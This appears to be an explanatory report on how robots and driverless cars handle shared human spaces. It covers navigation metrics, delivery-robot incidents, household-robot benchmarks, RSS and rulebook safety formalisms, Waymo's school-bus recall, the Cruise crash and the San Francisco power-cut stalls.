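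The robot still has to turn the answer into movement. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) describes this as the fundamental difficulty. An answer such as "Pass behind the man on the left" contains no distances or speeds, and it may arrive late. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres during a two-second delay, which is enough to make a sensible answer wrong.

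In *G2-Nav* (2026), a language model rates areas of the scene and the people in it but does not steer the robot. Other software turns the ratings into a cost map like those set by hand. Just before the robot plans its path, a much faster check looks for dangers the slow model may have missed. The developers report safe and socially compliant driving in real-world experiments.

A related test suggests that this division of labour helps. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) compared robots that follow spoken or written directions in ten real scenes. A single network working from colour images succeeded 61% of the time in simulation but 22% on the physical robot. A system that separated high-level decisions from movement reached 51%. The test measured whether robots got to the right place, not whether they were polite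 to people on the way.

### Scoring a robot's manners

Researchers count collisions first, but a robot can avoid every collision and still be unpleasant to share a corridor with. They therefore also measure how long the robot spends in people's personal space and how much it delays people compared with an unobstructed walk. To capture what distances and times miss, they ask people to rate the robot. Golchoubian and colleagues, for example, averaged three questionnaire items into a score for perceived safety. Asking people after every run is slow, so some researchers train models to predict such ratings.

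The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as with the two paths past the standing person. Robot A takes the direct path and Robot B takes the detour, both at 1 metre per second.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled (m) | 10.00 | 10.14 |
| Path efficiency (straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled) | 100% | 98.6% |
| Closest approach to the person (m) | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Time within 1.2 m (s) | 2.3 | 0 |
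| Time within 0.45 m (s) | 0.4 | 0 |

Robot A scores better on efficiency and Robot B on comfort. A researcher could combine the two into a single score by subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from path efficiency for each second of intrusion. Robot A then ranks first if the deduction is below about 0.6 points per second, and Robot B ranks first if it is higher. The measurements don't determine how large the deduction should be.

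The comparison also leaves out other people in the corridor. If Robot B's detour makes a woman coming the other way stop for two seconds, the robot has spared one person discomfort by delaying another. Francis and colleagues treat safety, comfort, politeness and the other social principles as separate objectives whose weights depend on the context. If a benchmark reports only a combined score, anyone who wants to use the robot somewhere else can't see those weights.

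### Delivery robots on the pavement

Companies such as Starship, Serve Robotics and Coco run wheeled delivery robots on public pavements. More than 20 US states class these robots as pedestrians, according to *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026). That status allows them on the pavement but doesn't settle whether the robot or the person should give way when there isn't room for both.

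In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship robot had blocked the kerb ramp she needed while she was crossing a busy road. She was still in the road when the lights changed. The robot had stopped to wait, which would not have hindered most pedestrians because they could have stepped onto the kerb beside it. Seven years later, Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* cites the same complaint, that the robots block people using wheelchairs and other mobility aids.

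Other reports involve injuries and damage. McClure describes a cyclist in New Jersey who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury in an incident with a delivery robot. International Business Times' *Counting the Collisions* reports that in late March 2026 a Serve robot smashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and a Coco robot hit another. Both companies accepted responsibility and paid for the repairs. The article suggests poor maps as a cause, since cities record pavement widths and the objects on pavements much less carefully than roads. It also describes Coco's robots as remotely piloted, so the Coco crash may have been a person's mistake.

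Next City describes two delivery robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out. In Glendale, California, a councillor saw a similar stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. The council is considering a temporary ban. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small parts of the city. After he and his family had to dodge a robot on a walk, Chicago resident John Roberts started a petition to suspend them throughout the city until they pass safety tests. The petition has about 4,400 signatures.

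Companies answer that the robots are safe and replace car trips, and Starship says the public needs time to get used to them. The official who manages Santa Monica's programme says complaints are rare in the city, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots. But complaints are a poor measure of how often robots push people aside, because few people who step off a pavement to avoid one write to the council. Nobody can calculate a rate to compare companies or cities without a count of encounters as well as incidents.

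### Household tasks in unfamiliar homes

In a home, a robot also has to handle objects. Many developers use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm and hand movements. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented one called π0.5, tested it in homes that were not in its training data and called it "far from perfect". Later that year, *RoboChallenge* (2025) measured an average success rate of 43.7% for π0.5 on a set of tabletop tasks. The model placed shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts, cleared a dining table in 10% and never finished making a vegetarian sandwich.

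The best published result in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, a California humanoid robot company. In September 2026 it tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, after training on those tasks elsewhere. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model without prior training on Figure's large collection of videos of people succeeded in about 9%.

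Figure gave the robot no credit for partial success in these attempts and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each. A robot that succeeded with each toy 96.2% of the time would clear 15 toys in 56% of attempts, assuming that each toy is independent of the others. The results are Figure's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

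A larger test by university researchers and partner companies produced much lower success rates. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories, between 17 September and 28 October. The operators made up tasks using whatever was at hand and did not know which of two competing models was in control. The researchers compared five vision-language-action models with three general-purpose ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of the eight succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing objects.

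In a separate part of the study, the five specialised models first received 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test.

| Test | Preparation for the task | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes | Training elsewhere | 56% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, easiest improvised tasks | None | 30.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hardest improvised tasks | None | 0.4% |
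| π0.5 with two robot arms | 100 demonstrations on site | 93.6% |
| Five models on a humanoid | 100 demonstrations on site | 0% |

The rows cover different robots and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the models. But they suggest that familiarity accounts for much of the difference, since π0.5 was among the models that did badly on improvised tasks. The general-purpose models were not built for robots, yet in 901 comparisons with a specialised model on the same task, they got further in 394 and less far in 265.

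### What a failed attempt costs

A success rate counts every failure the same, even though a badly folded towel only needs refolding and a dropped glass has to be swept up before a child steps on the pieces. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, written by a product-liability lawyer, lists worse possibilities, including a robot that topples over, grips too hard or can't reliably tell a child from an adult.

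Nguyen and colleagues let operators stop any attempt that might damage the robot or its surroundings, and scored stopped attempts as failures with no progress. For safety, they ended one model's drawer test after one attempt and another model's microwave test after nine. The results give both models a success rate of zero, the same as a model that reached for the drawer and missed harmlessly.

Common-sense safety means noticing a hazard that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a plastic bowl next to a hot hob. A test of it has to check both whether the robot finished the task and whether it created a danger. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%*, citing a Forbes article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots complete about 12% of household tasks safely, compared with 89.4% success in controlled simulations. It also reports that robots often fail when they must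 both finish a task and do it safely. The two percentages come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure safety alone.

For cars, the yardstick is about one injury crash per 61,000 hours of human driving. Imagine a home robot that attempts ten tasks an hour and succeeds in 56% of them, which leaves 4.4 failures an hour. If one failure in 100 breaks something, the household loses an object every 23 hours of work. If one in 10,000 injures somebody, there is an injury every 2,300 hours or so, about 27 times as often as for the average driver. To match the driver, the robot could injure someone in no more than one of every

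61,000 × 4.4 ≈ 268,000 failures.

Figure's 420 attempts, 183 of which failed, are far too few to show whether a robot meets that standard. The comparison is also rough, because a pinched finger and a car crash can both count as one injury.

Developers can reduce the harm robots do when they fail, even if they fail just as often. Figure's latest humanoid has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The company 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, offers to have a person supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The supervisor may stop the robot before it drops a glass, but can also see into the buyer's home.

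## Writing unwritten rules as formulas, and what happens when they conflict

A car that copies local drivers will also copy their failure to stop for pedestrians. To prevent this, engineers can write down what a careful driver does as a set of rules and have the software reject any plan that breaks them. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems to carmakers, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

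They start from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable one accident at a time, which doesn't help a program that has to decide within a tenth of a second. The program can't rule out every crash either. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no escape if one of them swerves into it. Human drivers accept this and assume that others will misbehave only within certain limits. RSS turns the limits into numbers and builds five rules on them:

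1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if someone else takes it.
4. Take care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Other drivers can still hit a car that follows these rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to prove that such a car never causes a crash if others stay within the assumed limits. They preferred a proof to test mileage partly because any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again.

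### A safe following distance

For the first rule, picture one car following another in a single lane when the driver in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may still be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes too. The gap was safe if the cars have not touched by the time both have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the smallest safe gap as

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

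or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared in that time and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. The safe gap is

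20 + 1 + 22² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The rear car travels 21 metres before it starts to brake. It is then moving at 22 metres per second and needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. If the rear car also brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance falls to 30.25 metres and the safe gap shrinks to about 26 metres.

When the gap gets too small, RSS allows the car to use up its response time, but then requires it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap is safe when the car sets off, and must pass through the smallest safe value before it can shrink to nothing. At that point there is just enough room to stop behind a car that brakes at B. The car therefore either recovers a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies to whatever happens next. With several cars nearby,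 the software calculates the permitted acceleration for each one separately and applies the strictest limit, which takes little computing.

### Numbers that somebody has to choose

The proof holds for any parameter values, but the safe gap depends heavily on them. The last column below assumes 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second, each keeping exactly the safe gap.

| Own braking (m/s²) | Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
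|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 26 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 1,970 |
| 4 | 8 | 57 | 1,170 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 82 | 830 |

Driving instructors often teach a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. There is no mathematical reason to prefer that figure to 26 or 57. The unwritten rule about how close is too close is now expressed in the values chosen for b and B.

If B is too low, the guarantee fails. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 56.5 metres and the driver in front brakes at 10 instead of 8. She stops in 20 metres, 5 fewer than the formula assumed. If the car behind does no more than the formula requires, it hits her at about 6 metres per second. If B is unlimited, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped, and traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what all drivers may assume about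 each other. They also accept different values for ice, rain and machines that react quickly. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 needs a gap of only 13 metres under the formula, but the driver in front would probably think it was tailgating her.

Merging is harder still, because a car needs a safe gap both in front and behind. At 10 metres per second, with every car braking at 8 metres per second squared, each gap must be 13.75 metres, so a 5-metre car needs 32.5 metres between two other cars. In the earlier example of a car stuck on a ramp, the cars in traffic were 20 metres apart. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject any version of the rules that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because it would block traffic. With these values, though, the car would still have to wait for another driver to make room.

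Mobileye illustrates the fourth rule with a child who might step out from between parked cars on a residential street. If the child could appear 3 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can't safely exceed 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. Mobileye points out that no human driver goes that slowly, because society accepts some risk in return for getting around. It wants regulators to formally define "reasonable risk", as speed limits already do in part.

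### What the proof leaves out

RSS only partly removes the need to predict human behaviour. Mobileye says it removes that need because the car prepares for the worst case, but a braking limit of 8 metres per second squared is itself a prediction that the driver in front will not brake harder. This is much simpler than predicting where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, and a regulator can inspect it.

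*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper also objects that because the original version of RSS states its rules in equations of motion and ordinary prose, nobody can derive their logical consequences. It restates the rules in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions.

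A later paper, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), partly addresses the complaint about rigour. It describes a proof, checked by the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X, that cars following the rules for speeding up and braking do not collide. The researchers then converted the verified model into Python code, preserving the proof, and used the code to look for differences between the model and a driving simulator. The proof covers movement along the lane but not steering.

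A proof about planning doesn't help if the inputs are wrong. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept discarding its record of how Elaine Herzberg had been moving, so a formula that uses speeds would have received bad values. Mobileye treats perception error as a separate problem, because people can agree on whether a car was there even when they disagree about who should have yielded. It uses two perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each misses a critical object once in 10,000 times and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But heavy rain can degrade both at once, and then they miss the same object more often than that. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, lists later projects that build uncertain perception into the rules or fit the parameters to recordings of ordinary driving.

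RSS is also a theory of who causes a crash, and the choice that avoids blame is not always the one that does the least damage. Deciding whether to put avoiding blame or limiting damage first means setting priorities between rules.

### Ranking safety, law and courtesy

Earlier sections described planners that add up penalties for risk, delay and discomfort. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and each second across a double line adds 10. Such a planner would choose a collision over 101 seconds on the wrong side of the line. Engineers can raise the collision penalty, but enough small offences will always outweigh it.

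A rulebook ranks the rules instead. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the version they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, this might be the number of seconds spent above the limit. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

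If the rules are ranked in a single list, the planner compares two paths on the top rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie. Censi and colleagues also allow two rules to have no fixed order. Path x is then at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly than y does.

Their first example is a justified violation. A car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane. It can stay in the lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If it had room to stop, both paths would satisfy the collision rule, and the rule against crossing the line would keep it in its lane. The planner needs no special exception for when crossing is allowed.

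The choice is harder when the other lane is also occupied. In a test with nuTonomy's research car, Censi and colleagues presented the planner with two simulated vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With one rule against all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. With the rule against at-fault collisions ranked above the rule against collisions that others cause, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say the second ranking, which keeps the car blameless but makes the impact harder, captures the idea behind RSS.

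Ranking also has a weakness, because the slightest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the top rule measured every trace of collision risk, the car would never leave the kerb, since waiting is always a little safer. Engineers therefore have to decide how much risk to treat as zero. Censi and colleagues set a threshold for the distance to a parked car, above which there is no penalty. They suggest learning the threshold from local drivers, so that a car in Boston can pass more closely than one elsewhere. Hand-written safety rules at the top of the ranking limit the harm from bad driving examples.

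At the time, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against frightening farm animals, sorted into roughly a dozen ranked groups. Human safety ranks first, and comfort and progress rank last. Censi and colleagues consider the order in between open to debate, and they want public regulation rather than engineers to settle the priorities that affect safety and liability.

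They also prove that engineers can add a new rule at the very bottom without reversing any choice the old rules had settled. Adding one anywhere else can change previously correct decisions. A courtesy such as keeping out of a bus's way would therefore be safest near the bottom, well below the duty to stop for children.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In every state, drivers in both directions must stop on a two-lane road without a median, but the rules for wider roads vary (Education Week, 2026). Education Week also cites a survey-based estimate that drivers break these laws 42 million times a year.

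On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car pulled out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove along the other side past the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

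Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features for keeping clear of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars waiting for a school bus now calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, so they drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

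Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a hotfix, a correction released outside the regular schedule. It reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work on them. The company linked the defect to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

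The Austin school district had meanwhile asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety engineer Koopman, quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo told a local television station that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. That figure covers all driving, so it is little evidence of how the cars behave near school buses.

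### Counts that don't match

The reported totals for these incidents measure different things. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the 19 instances from the Austin district's November 2025 letter. By 6 January 2026, the district knew of 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The Atlanta figure comes from The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

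| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it linked to the August release |
| 19 | Austin school district | Violations listed in its November 2025 letter |
| 20 | Austin school district | Violations in the school year up to early January 2026 |
| 6 | Atlanta Public Schools | Violations it reported |

The two Austin totals overlap, and some of Waymo's 12 citations are probably in both, so the numbers can't be added. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin, a figure that leaves out everything that happened there after the letter.

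Some of the incidents may have had a different cause. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes recordings from Austin in which cars drove past the first stop arm on a bus, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. The defect in the recall report affected cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, but a car that brakes only after passing the first arm may have recognised the signal too late. Waymo and the district collected data together on different light patterns and conditions, which would make sense if recognition was part of the problem.

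Human drivers in Austin pass stopped buses too. NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. Twenty violations by Waymo's cars would be about 0.3% of that number. If those cars made up 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they passed them illegally about as often as everyone else, and if they made up 0.03%, they did so ten times as often. Koopman roughly estimates that it may have been ten times as often. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to work this out.

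### The morning of 12 January

Violations continued after the hotfix. Education Week mentions one in Austin on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross the street to a waiting bus. The best-documented case occurred on 12 January 2026. The NTSB reconstructed it from video in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

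At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past in the lane to its right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

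### Prediction, priority, advice and testing

The change to the prediction software triggered the behaviour in the recall. Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether the new method was learned from data, although the forecasting models its researchers publish are. A bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for anyone to clear the road, but software that predicts the bus is trying to pull away will treat a car in front of the bus as an obstacle.

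If the duty to stay stopped had come first, the wrong prediction would have done no harm, because the car would have waited even after calculating that it was holding up the bus. The wrong priority caused no visible trouble as long as the predictions were right, which may be why nobody at Waymo had noticed it. Waymo doesn't say that it uses a rulebook, but it describes the remedy as a change of priority. The updated software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo also named a misplaced priority as a possible cause in its June 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes. The right ranking is not always obvious, and somebody at Waymo still has to decide what a car should do if an ambulance comes up behind it while the bus's stop arm is out.

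On 12 January, the immediate problem was human advice, because the software had stopped the car correctly and asked the right question. The NTSB does not explain why the worker answered "No", and nothing in its account suggests that the software had judged the car to be in the way. But Waymo's design allowed one wrong answer to release the car. Under a stricter design, "Yes" would hold the car, and "No" would release it only if the cameras no longer detected the signals. This would protect against careless answers, but it would strand a car whenever its cameras mistook a parked bus for an active one, and such mistakes are one reason to ask a person at all. Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in a letter what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria it used for letting a car proceed.

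Testing before release failed to catch the August defect. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, days after the release reached most of the fleet. Before the NTSB published its account, Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it alone, and if it was new, the company's checks had missed it and millions of safe miles with earlier software had not predicted it. According to Waymo's recall report, at least this defect was new.

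Waymo also tested the hotfix before sending it out. A test for a known defect can confirm that the defect is gone but miss other reasons a car might pass a bus, such as a wrong answer from Michigan. Koopman counts two failed fixes. He suspects that systems trained end to end, with one network from camera to steering, would have particular trouble with a stop sign that means something different on a bus than on a post, but he says the root cause is unknown.

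### Did the remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which mentions "a large number of reported incidents" without giving the total. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the hotfix. The agency is also examining what caused these later incidents, but had not published any findings by mid-November.

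The cars could have improved even if most incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo completed the hotfix about nine weeks after the August release came into wide use, and the query came almost a year after that. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next fifty, the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters. Even so, 30 incidents would be far more than a complete remedy should leave.

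Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone detecting the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on bystanders. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, the company will answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time.

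## When stopping or asking a person is not safe

Driverless cars have a fallback procedure for situations their software can't handle. The software first has to detect that it is unsure. The car then slows down or stops and sends a question to remote assistance, as the Waymo car in Austin did when a worker gave it the wrong answer about a school bus. If no useful answer comes, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The procedure works if the car can stop somewhere harmless and somebody is free to answer. Each of these assumptions has failed publicly in San Francisco.

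### The fallback chain

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote assistance, and their replies describe what a vehicle does when help doesn't come or doesn't solve the problem. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says that a lorry whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional says its cars stop and send a remote assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves it or suggests another, and the car carries out the plan only if its sensors show that the way is clear. If that doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

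Most of the companies say nobody can drive their cars remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

"Minimal risk" can describe stopping places as different as a lay-by and the middle of a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith says he has pressed for four years for a minimum standard in SAE's definition. He says that if a car waits for advice by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

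### How software estimates its own doubt

A neural network usually gives a probability with each answer, for example 90% that a traffic light is dark and 10% that glare is hiding a green one. These probabilities are useful if the network is calibrated, meaning that lights given a 90% probability of being dark are dark nine times out of ten. Engineers can check this on recordings and rescale the probabilities. But the check covers only situations like those in the recordings, and a network can give a very high probability to a wrong answer in an unfamiliar scene.

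Another method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If five networks put the probability that a bus is flashing its lights between 93% and 96%, the scene is probably familiar to them, but if their answers range from 20% to 99%, it probably isn't. Networks trained on the same recordings can also share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer. A third sign of doubt is an answer that keeps changing. Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg repeatedly before the Tempe crash, but Uber hadn't designed it to slow down in response.

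Engineers have to choose how much doubt should lead a car to ask a person for help. If they set the threshold too low, cars stop and ask about things they could have handled, and if they set it too high, cars act on mistakes. Unnecessary requests are easy to find because every request leaves a record. But when a car doesn't ask and should have, the company may learn of it only through a crash or a complaint.

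Suppose a wrong move costs 1,000 points and the delay from asking costs 1. With an assistant who is always right, the car should ask whenever its chance of a wrong move exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the assistant is wrong once in 200 answers and the car always follows the advice, asking costs

1 + 1,000 ÷ 200 = 6 points

on average, so the threshold rises to 6 in 1,000. If the assistants are so busy that the delay costs 20 points, the threshold becomes 25 in 1,000. A car with a fixed threshold therefore asks too often just when the assistants have least time to answer.

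Waymo says its cars sometimes send questions to a human agent even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent replies. Extra questions do little harm as long as the car keeps moving while it waits.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured but survived.

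Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, filed that November, says the software mistook the crash for a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

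Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock, because a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Here the software was wrong about what had happened, and pulling over caused further injuries. Asking a remote assistant would have helped only if the car had waited for the reply. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that, by its account, a car in the same situation would stay still. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. It didn't explain in the letter how a car first checks that nobody is underneath.

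California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, the company had withheld the fact that its car dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had played officials a video of the crash without explaining what it showed, and that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

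### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The San Francisco power cut strained the earlier step in the chain, asking a person. A fault at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. In some cases, though, the software asks a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

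The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Smart Cities Dive, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
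| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of obstructing cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to Waymo, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve. Its summary also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is the number of stops, not cars.

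Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, since the count also includes cars stuck in traffic jams. Even if all of them happened at dark signals, there was at most about one long stop for every four or five crossings. Most crossings evidently went well, but a few cars that stopped in the wrong places were enough to block streets.

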